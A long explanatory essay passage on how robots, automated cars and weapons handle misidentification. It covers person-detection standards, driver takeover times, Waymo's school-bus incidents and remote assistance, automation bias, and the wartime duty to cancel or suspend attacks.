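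The police had by then established how the man died, what he had been sent to do and what kind of machine killed him, but they had only inferred from the footage why it moved. Kim reported for the Associated Press, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine. But investigators were still checking whether the machine was defective or badly designed, and the answer matters for liability.

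If the second official is right, the robot's sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot then closed on the man holding the box because nothing made it stop for a person. A working presence sensor might have saved him if it stayed on during inspections, but a more accurate box detector would not have. CBS News doesn't mention whether the robot had a presence sensor. An inspector may need the machine running to test it, so he is the person most likely to be inside the fence with the safeguards off.

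### When software decides what is a person

Presence sensing works best where the space around the robot normally stays empty. A mobile robot in a warehouse passes shelves and pallets all day, and a humanoid may carry boxes along the same aisles as people. In a shared workspace, whatever enters might be a worker's hand or the next part to be assembled. A learned vision system could tell people from objects, but if it labelled a person "box", that person would get no protection, even if the sensors had measured their position perfectly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs would catch only some of these errors.

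A classifier must be very accurate to be relied on to stop a robot near people. Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, using performance levels from a (the lowest) to e. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a worker steps into a robot's path ten times an hour, and a classifier misses the worker for the whole of one approach in 100,000, it fails once in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit for level d. To reach level d, it would have to miss fewer than one approach in ten million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a miss.

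That comparison is rough, because performance levels were developed mainly for faults in components, and a classifier can miss a person without any fault. SICK, which sells safety sensors, explains in *More safety for humans and machines* that the previous edition of ISO 10218-2 often required performance level d whatever the robot or its task, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each safety function based on the risk. For robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, the usual level is only b, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

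Stopping a humanoid can itself be dangerous. A robot arm can lock its joints and lose power safely, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid working behind a light curtain. The robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the curtain when someone comes through.

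The paper's formula for a fixed curtain is *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is the approach speed, *T* the total stopping time and *C* the distance a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, *C* is about 0.13 m. If an arm stops within 0.4 s and a person walks in at 1.6 m/s, the curtain must be 0.77 m from the hazard. If a humanoid approaching at 0.5 m/s needs 1 s to regain its balance and stop, the distance becomes (1.6 + 0.5) × 1 + 0.13 = 2.23 m. The stopping times in both examples are invented. The paper proposes using the longest measured stopping time and limiting the robot's route and speed, but it doesn't claim that the resulting distance is certified.

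### What the rules require

The current ISO standards give only partial guidance on learned person detectors. The camera-based safeguards listed in ISO 13855 use reference patterns or stereo vision, and both methods can detect that something is there without recognising it as a person. ISO 10218 is for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of its first part excludes both service robots that interact with the public and applications on mobile platforms. However, ISO 13855 has added distance calculations for mobile machines, so the standards partly cover mobile robots.

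The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be deadly with a knife. Similarly, a person detector may work well in a bright assembly hall but badly in a cold store where everyone wears a hooded coat.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be designed so that errors in their logic don't lead to hazardous situations. Protective devices must keep people from reaching moving parts, and those parts must stop if a component fails. If a classifier mislabels a worker with high confidence, the machine can keep running without breaching the last requirement, because no component has failed, but it would still breach the duty to keep people from reaching moving parts.

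An outside body must assess the conformity of safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's summary. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. They must record data on their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep that data available to authorities for a year. Such records could settle a dispute like the one over the Goseong death.

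The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". According to Intertek (2025), a testing company, it is unclear whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold or also the much more common models that stay fixed after training. Under the narrow reading, most person detectors would not need the compulsory outside assessment for machine learning. A fixed model's behaviour doesn't drift, but it keeps making the errors it made when training ended. The separate list of devices that detect people also covers fixed models, but outside assessment isn't always compulsory for devices on that list.

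In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment that removes machinery from the main product rules of its AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that software is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards, and that workers can die if it fails. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, and it sets the same date for the AI Act's own duties on high-risk products, so moving machinery to the other regulation does not in itself cause a delay. Whether the move weakens protection will depend on requirements the Commission has not yet written. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what those requirements will cover, and reports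 that no harmonised standard for AI exists under the regulation yet.

### Presence sensing or classification

Classifying what is approaching could let a robot avoid needless stops and adjust its speed. The robot could run at full speed beside a cart, slow down for a person, or leave more room for someone walking backwards with a load. This matters most in shared workspaces, where a robot that stopped for everything might get almost no work done.

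Some of these gains don't require classification. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary halts partly to the assumption that people keep walking at a constant speed. Its method also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get during a worst-case stop. A worker approaching at 1.6 m/s but slowing by 2 m/s² covers 0.48 m in 0.4 s, compared with 0.64 m at constant speed. A worker speeding up at that rate covers 0.80 m, so including acceleration can also reveal a danger that would be missed by assuming constant speed.

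Parma and colleagues tried two versions in simulation and on a UR10e, an industrial arm, and compared them with a standard industrial module. The second version adjusted the robot's speed, and the robot strayed 63% less from the planned path than with the first. This figure doesn't measure how many stops either version would prevent in a factory.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses person detection to plan safety zones and leaves stopping the robot to the laser scanner. A camera system tracks people over time and maps where they usually are. The method then proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and space. If the cameras miss someone, the proposed layout may be less efficient, but the scanner can still stop the robot for that person, provided the new zones keep the full separation distance. The zones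 should keep that distance even where the map shows nobody, because an inspector may go there once a year.

A classifier can safely have a larger role if it can slow the robot but never cancel a presence stop. In the earlier example, it could control the robot's speed when objects are more than 1.19 m away, while a scanner stops the robot for anything closer. If the classifier labels a worker "cart", the robot stays at full speed for too long, but the scanner still stops it in time because the 1.19 m distance is calculated for full speed. Letting the classifier overrule the scanner would recover more output, since carts could pass close to the arm without stopping it, but a single wrong label could then kill someone.

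This arrangement doesn't suit a robot that takes parts from a person's hand, because the hand is always inside the protective field. For that work, ISO 10218-2 provides another method, which limits the robot's power and force so that contact doesn't injure the person. The robot then has to be slow or light, and whatever it holds has to be harmless too.

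## Handing the decision to a person

A robot that has stopped for something it can't identify can usually wait for a worker to come and look. But anyone correcting a moving car's mistake has to understand the scene before the car reaches the person or object it misidentified. Whether they can do this in time depends on where they are, what they can see and what they can change.

### Three kinds of handover

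The person on board can take over the driving. An employee elsewhere can also steer and brake the car over a radio link, which SAE's taxonomy calls remote driving. In remote assistance, the employee only gives information or advice, such as the answer to a question, and the automated driving system keeps control of the car's motion. Brettin and colleagues point out that remote assistance needs an automated driving system, while remote driving works without one. Remote assistants mostly use a mouse and keyboard, for example to set points for the car to drive through.

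| | What the person can see | What the person can change | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on board | The road itself, once they look up | Steering and braking | A Level 3 car should eventually stop |
| Remote driving | Camera images, slightly delayed | Steering and braking, also with a delay | The car needs an automatic fallback |
| Remote assistance | Camera images and the car's question | One decision, or the path round an obstacle | The car waits or continues by its own rules |

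A person on board is well placed to catch a misidentification because they don't depend on the car's sensors. If they are looking, they can see that what the car labelled a box is actually a child. A remote driver depends on the cameras, which may be impaired by the same conditions that caused the error, such as low sun. A remote assistant typically looks only when the car requests help, and the car doesn't request it when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

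Remote driving adds a transmission delay. If an image takes 0.2 s to arrive and a command takes 0.1 s to return, a car at 14 m/s travels 4.2 m in that time, plus the distance it covers while the employee reacts. The link can also fail. Brettin and colleagues note that SAE's taxonomy lists stopping in the lane as one way to limit the damage after a failure, but does not treat this as reaching a minimal risk condition.

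### The transition demand

A transition demand is an automated vehicle's request that the person on board take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to keep driving after it issues one and to step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It may begin earlier only if there is a severe failure.

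Ten seconds' warning suits a limit that the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 300 m in that time. If nobody responds and it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 112.5 m to stop, so it has to identify the limit more than 400 m ahead.

Misidentification rarely leaves that much time. Suppose the software has labelled something as a vehicle moving with the traffic, and recognises at 100 m that it is standing still in the lane. At 30 m/s, the car would reach the object in 3.3 s, and the ten seconds would end 200 m beyond it.

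The regulation requires the car to brake by itself in an emergency, whether or not it has also issued a transition demand, and allows it to keep control until the danger has passed. In the example, braking at 4.5 m/s² is still enough at 100 m, so the car doesn't reach the regulation's emergency threshold of 5 m/s² until 90 m, a third of a second later. If the car only sounded an alarm during that third of a second, it would lose 10 m of braking distance.

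### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Some studies measure only until the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject that measure because it mostly captures a reflex and varies little between situations, unlike the time to a conscious input.

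One analysis in the review covers 520 takeovers from the literature. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 s but ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. In another analysis, which used reports from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 s. Those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so their times are little use for predicting how quickly someone who has been reading would take over.

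The review's examples give an idea of what slows people down:

| Situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young drivers, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Young drivers on the phone, medium traffic | 3.70 s | 0.97 s |
| Young drivers reading, light traffic, no urgency | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
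| Older drivers reading, light traffic, no urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

The first three rows come from one experiment and the last two from another, so times can be compared fairly only within each group. Dense traffic added almost a second even for drivers with nothing else to do. Older drivers took longer than younger ones when reading, but the experiment in the first three rows found no significant difference by age.

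The mean takeover time is a poor basis for a safety rule because a minority of drivers take far longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's study of non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A ten-second takeover period would have ended long before the slowest driver took control.

According to the review, drivers given too little time to take over tend to overreact, while those given far too much become less alert or take an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. That could work well for the end of a motorway. After a misidentification, though, the car's speed and its distance from the object already determine how much time the driver has, and the car can only gain more by slowing down.

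### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A driver can respond quickly and still take over badly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers each complete nine takeovers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway with a 100 km/h limit while the driver did a memory task on a screen. Seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, the car beeped three times and displayed a text alert, and the driver had to take over and change lanes. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 m in seven seconds.

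The researchers recorded the drivers' eye movements and asked them how aware they had been of the scene and how hard the task had been. They then tested how well these measures predicted performance in the 466 takeovers with usable data. Drivers who were more aware of the scene responded faster, especially in the reflexive part of the response. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on "spare capacity", meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the moment. These are statistical associations, and some of the measures are the drivers' own ratings. But they suggest that a car that monitors only its driver's response speed would miss much of what makes a takeover safe.

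The task was also easier than recovering from a misidentification. The system detected its limit and warned the driver in time, and the reason for the warning was clearly visible on a straight road. A driver who looks up because the software has just reclassified an object may first have to find it.

Cars often check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, earlier studies found both to be weak signs of a safe takeover. Sun, Wang and colleagues built a model that uses the driver's first steering and pedal inputs to continually update its estimates of how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly they react to objects that approach fast, and how delayed their actions are. It uses these estimates to predict whether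 the next few seconds will be dangerous. In tests with 41 people, it detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than a version that didn't update its estimates. A car could use such a model to determine when to keep helping after the driver has taken the wheel. However, the model needs driver inputs to learn from, and there are few in a 3.3-second emergency.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They picked out 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each case, they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 30 m that shrinks by 5 m every second gives 6 s.

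In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 s. This doesn't prove that the drivers made things worse, since a closing gap keeps closing until braking takes effect, and the assistance might have done no better. But the most dangerous moment often came after the handover, when a system that had switched itself off could no longer help.

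These drivers were supervising, and many had started to act before the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou reviewed a wider set of 6,206 takeovers by hand. In 65.6% of those with any braking or steering, the driver's first input came before the assistance switched off. A driver who was watching a film when the car asked them to take over would start later.

### Failures without a warning

Most takeover experiments begin with a request to the driver, but a car that hasn't detected its error doesn't issue one. Fewer studies examine these silent failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly after the lane-keeping system silently failed, and strayed further out of their lane. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

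Wang and colleagues tested whether a windscreen display could help. In a simulator, 48 drivers each met six silent failures, in which the system missed a hazard or planned a path into it and gave no alarm. In three failures the hazard was in full view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, for instance behind a parked car visible from about 70 m away. Some drivers had no display. Others saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both.

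The boxes improved the drivers' awareness of the scene the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. The displays seemed to improve takeovers mainly by improving awareness. The results are preliminary because only about six drivers tested each combination of the four displays and two lighting conditions, and all the drivers were experienced and between 23 and 42. It's also unclear whether more trust is desirable when the system is about to hit someone.

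The boxes helped because a driver who can see a pedestrian with no box around her knows that the car hasn't detected her. The display might also reveal a misclassification, since it used blue for pedestrians and red for vehicles and obstacles, but Wang and colleagues tested only missing boxes, not wrong colours. In either case the driver has to be watching. A Level 2 driver is required to watch, but a Level 3 driver may be reading when the car makes such a mistake, and would get no alert to look up.

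### Brake first, hand over afterwards

The takeover times can be applied to the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary object 100 m ahead. This assumes that full braking is 7 m/s², the brakes respond at once, and the driver needs the review's average of 2.72 s to take over.

| Order of actions | Result |
|---|---|
| The car alerts the driver and holds its speed; the driver then brakes fully | Impact at 25 m/s (91 km/h) |
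| The car alerts the driver and brakes at 4 m/s²; the driver then brakes fully | Stops 7 m short |
| The car brakes fully at once | Stops 36 m short |

With the first order of actions, the car travels 82 m before the driver does anything. To avoid the object, the driver would have to brake within 1.2 s. If the car is already slowing at 4 m/s², the driver has 3.7 s. Judging by the review's figures, that is still too short for many people in dense traffic, and if nobody responds, the car reaches the object at 10 m/s. The car therefore has to switch from gentle to full braking by itself, unless it has identified the object as harmless by then.

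A car should therefore brake first and then hand over to the driver. The driver's attention is useful for later decisions, such as whether to drive round the object, but it can't replace the first second of braking.

If a startled driver grabs the wheel and this switches the automated system off, the car may stop braking until the driver presses the pedal. At 25 m/s, it travels 12.5 m in half a second without brakes. A safer design keeps braking until the driver brakes harder or deliberately overrides it, since a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver understands the situation.

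The argument is even stronger for remote staff, and the response to the January 2026 crash near the Santa Monica school followed the right order. The NTSB reports that the Waymo car braked by itself and came to rest in its lane almost immediately after striking the child. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Consulting the agent before the impact could not have helped, but a person was well suited to deciding whom to call and when to move the car.

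### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. From the start of the 2025 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, or stopped and then drove on too soon.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove past before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. In Atlanta, another Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, then turned left round it and passed the stop arm on the other side, according to a letter from NHTSA to Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October.

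According to the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car could stop correctly for a bus, then determine that it might be blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. In Waymo's account, the car recognised the bus and was right to stop, but the rule for ending the stop was wrong.

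Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. It had already updated their software by 17 November, but its cars kept driving around stopped school buses. By 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 incidents, and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off, and a district spokesman said the company refused. Waymo pointed to its overall record and says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses, which are a tiny part of their driving.

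Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the number of incidents in Austin had reached about two dozen by late January, none involving a collision.

#### The remote employee's answer

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), one of the January incidents involved a person.

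At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus on its own side of the road.

The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, more than a thousand miles away, replied "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

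The machine stopped correctly and asked the right sort of question, then drove on because a person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no, what the agent could see, how long the answer took or what else the agent was doing. It has not yet determined a probable cause. Five human drivers with a direct view of the bus also passed it.

The question may have been part of the problem. It covered two things, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were off. An agent who wasn't sure needed a third answer, "can't tell", that would keep the car stopped.

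How much the car should trust the agent's answer matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's software estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly in 2% of cases. A "No" then lowers the probability from 70% to about 4.5%. Suppose also that passing a loading bus is on average 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly. By the rule for staying halted, the car should wait unless the probability is below about 1%, so one agent's "No" isn't enough. If a second agent looked independently and also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.1%, and the car could go.

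An even simpler rule is for the car to wait until the school bus's stop arms fold in. A remote agent could then lengthen a stop but not end one that the car's own sensors still support, just as a factory can let a classifier slow a robot but not override the scanner. The car would sometimes wait too long behind a broken-down bus, which an agent could report to a supervisor.

#### The federal query

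The NTSB added a 25 March incident in Austin to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes" of the later incidents, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

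Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. Austin's figures are probably more complete than most, because the bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles.

If wrong answers from agents explain several of the later incidents, another software update may not be the right remedy. The company would have to change the question agents are asked, the images they see, their training, or how much authority a single answer has.

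### Many cars asking at once

In December 2025, a large power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles. The company had to suspend its service for a time, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a remote check, and that a spike in these requests had caused a backlog.

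A company needs few remote assistants to cover an average day. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2–4% of the time. At those rates, one assistant would be busy for between 30% of a shift (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%).

That calculation assumes that the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once. In an invented example, a fleet of 300 cars has 20 assistants, or one for every 15 cars. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the assistants can answer 40 questions a minute. A power cut then turns off the traffic lights, and every car reaches a dark junction after two minutes' driving and asks for confirmation. The assistants need 7.5 minutes to answer all 300 cars once. Once the queue settles, each car therefore repeatedly drives for 2 minutes, waits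 for 5 and spends half a minute getting its answer. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about a minute and a quarter, but the 20 extra assistants would have almost nothing to do on days without a power cut.

Reducing the number of questions makes more sense. One assistant could confirm for all the cars at once that the lights in a district are out. Cars could cross quiet dark junctions without asking, and the company could stop sending new passengers into the area before the streets fill up. Any car that still has to wait for an answer should do so by the kerb, not in the junction.

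An attack, a network fault or a faulty software update could produce the same spike. To judge whether a company has enough remote staff, a regulator should therefore ask how long cars wait during the worst hour of the year, as well as how many cars each employee looks after. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports growing concern in the US Congress, where a Senate investigation has raised questions about how companies use remote operators.

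### The tendency to agree with the machine

People who work with a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions without checking them properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In a laboratory experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag events, students who had it missed more of them than students who didn't. They also often followed the aid's wrong instructions, although the other instruments contradicted it.

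Remote assistants are strongly tempted to approve the car's suggestions without checking them, because the suggestions are usually right. Suppose the car suggests answers to 1,000 questions and 980 are correct. An assistant who approves them all without looking scores 98%. An assistant who checks each one, catching 15 of the 20 errors but wrongly overruling 20 correct suggestions, scores 97.5%. A company that ranks its assistants by accuracy or speed rewards the one who catches no errors.

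A better measure is the share of the machine's errors that the assistant catches. The company can measure this by mixing in recorded scenes with suggestions it knows are wrong. It can also withhold the suggestion until the assistant has described the scene. Both take time, and neither is practical while a car is blocking a junction.

In the school-bus case in Austin, the car's question suggested a school bus and the agent contradicted it, so the case is not a clear example of automation bias. Assistants can evidently also err by distrusting the machine, perhaps because they have seen so many needless questions that they expect the answer to be no.

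### When a handover helps

The best argument for involving people is that they understand context. A remote assistant can work out that the man waving in the road is a police officer, that the children on the pavement are waiting for the bus, or that a hose across the street means there is a fire. Software may eventually learn each of these, but other unusual scenes will keep coming up. A person can also explain their decision afterwards, and many people would find a bad outcome easier to accept if somebody had made a judgement.

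However, the person often gets involved late and knows less than the designers assumed. The handover then does little for safety and mainly provides someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator in Tempe fits this description only in part. Uber's design left her to notice the danger without an alert, but she was also watching a video. In Austin, the agent in Michigan who answered "No" is easy to blame, but Waymo let that one answer send the car past the bus.

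Accountability depends on the same conditions as safety. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision if they had time to make it, could see what they needed to see, and were free to say they didn't know. The crew of an air-defence weapon with a few seconds to veto an engagement may have none of these. Some laws protect the person in an automated car from prosecution while the car drives itself.

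These conditions are usually easy to meet when the machine has already stopped. A picking robot that can't tell a box from a folded jacket can send a picture to somebody in an office and lose 20 seconds. A robotaxi beside the kerb can do the same, provided that enough people are on duty and the car stays still until someone answers. The conditions are somewhat harder to meet when a car on a motorway is approaching a foreseeable limit of what it can handle. Most drivers will take over within ten seconds, but the car has to be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't.

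A car that detects its mistake 100 m from someone while travelling at 30 m/s can't meet the conditions for a safe handover. More remote staff, a louder alarm or a better-trained driver would change very little. A manufacturer that lists any of these as its protection against misidentification at speed should have to show that the car can stop in time without them.

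## The duty in war to cancel or suspend an attack

The law of armed conflict has included a written duty to stop a mistaken attack since 1977, when states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

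More than 150 states have joined the treaty, but the United States and Israel have not. Customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as binding, applies to them instead. Neuman (2017), in *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, notes that states disagree about the exact scope and wording of the customary duties. Neuman used to head the Israeli military's international law department and was speaking in a personal capacity.

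### The elements of the rule

Paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who must stop the attack, whereas the duty to verify a target beforehand falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) argues that the duty to stop binds every member of the armed forces, including the pilot or gunner who carries out the attack. Someone who can see that the target is unlawful can't escape responsibility by pointing to orders. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it accepted the duties in paragraph 2 only for commanders of battalions and larger units, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Neuman also rejects such a limit, although in practice a soldier may have no means of taking some of the precautions. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that people must still judge whether an attack is lawful.

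The duty begins when the problem "becomes apparent". That suggests more than a passing doubt, but the attacker doesn't need proof. Quéguiner takes an example from Australia's military manual, in which aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre see a protective emblem on it, such as a red cross. They must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. If nobody can confirm that the target is military, they may not bomb it.

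There are three grounds for stopping. The first is that the target is not a military objective. An object counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage. The second is that the target has special protection, as hospitals and some cultural property do. The third is that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. This ground can apply even if the attacker has identified the target correctly, for example when a passenger train arrives on a bridge that the enemy uses for supplies.

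The third ground is the hardest to apply from inside a tank or cockpit. If an army plans to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river, one bridge may seem worth little to the crew ordered to hit it, although the whole operation has great value. Some lawyers conclude that only the people giving the orders can weigh the harm against the advantage. Quéguiner replies that a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge can't assume that the planners knew about them. The driver must at least hold fire until the civilians have left or someone has confirmed the order given the new facts.

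The treaty doesn't specify when to suspend and when to cancel. Suspension makes sense if the doubt can be resolved or the danger will pass, as with the civilians under the bridge. If the target turns out to be a school with no military use, there is nothing to wait for, and the attacker has to cancel.

An attacker can sometimes call off an attack even after releasing a weapon. At a press briefing in April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had launched a guided weapon at a radar and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

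### "Shall" and "everything feasible"

On its face, the customary rule is less strict than the treaty. The treaty requires the attack to stop, while the customary rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck state it in the ICRC's study of customary law (2005), requires each party to "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend" it.

Under a widely accepted definition that Neuman gives, a precaution is feasible if an attacker can actually take it in the situation at that moment, and both humanitarian and military concerns count as part of that situation. When Britain signed the treaty, its definition expressly let an attacker consider anything that might affect an operation's success. This wording seemed to let attackers put their own interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the treaty. What is feasible also depends on equipment. An army doesn't have to buy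 advanced surveillance drones, but if it has them and can reasonably spare them, it must use them.

The two versions often lead to the same result. If headquarters learns that a target is a school when an unguided bomb is already falling, nobody can stop the bomb, and a treaty can't sensibly require anyone to. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Horowitz and Scharre's remark that people have used weapons they could not recall since someone first threw a rock in anger.

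The wording matters more when stopping is possible but dangerous. Suppose a pilot can steer a bomb away from the school, but only by flying straight for ten seconds within range of an anti-aircraft gun. Under "shall", the pilot must do it, whereas under "everything feasible", the pilot could argue that the risk made it impracticable, since Neuman counts protecting one's own forces as a legitimate consideration. This argument would not help a pilot who knew the target was a school before releasing the bomb, because another rule forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects altogether.

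### Checking the target first

Article 57 separately requires planners to do "everything feasible to verify" before an attack that the target is military. Neuman lists several factors that affect how much checking this involves:

- how likely the original identification is to be wrong, and whether another check would settle the doubt
- how old the information is
- whether checking would take so long that the attack would probably fail
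- how many civilians a mistake would endanger
- what else the army needs its drones and other sensors for

Information about some targets goes out of date faster than information about others. A bunker that took years to build may still be a military objective months after the last report, but a fighter seen in a house several days ago may well have left. Neuman holds that the law requires a commander who can watch the target live to do so.

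Stopping an attack later does not make up for poor verification. The duties to verify and to stop are on the same list, and the attacker has to meet both. If a force bombed on suspicion and relied on stopping after the first strike, stopping would not help the people already hit.

Poor verification can also leave too little time to correct the error. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set up a committee to review NATO's 1999 air campaign. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) describes how, on 7 May, NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav military procurement office, and killed three people. An intelligence officer had located the office by a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions, and the databases used for checking did not have the embassy's correct location. Late in the process,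 an intelligence officer began to suspect that it was the wrong building, but the warning did not reach the senior managers who might have prevented the strike.

### Doubt and certainty

Under Article 50 of the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An attacker in doubt must still try to verify the target by looking for better evidence if that is feasible. The US Defense Department long denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, and adopted a version of it only in 2023.

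Some doubt about a target almost always remains, so the presumptions can't mean that every doubt rules out an attack. Neuman thinks a commander needs "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. Quéguiner thinks the commander must be convinced of this on all the information available, and that attacking on suspicion alone violates the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

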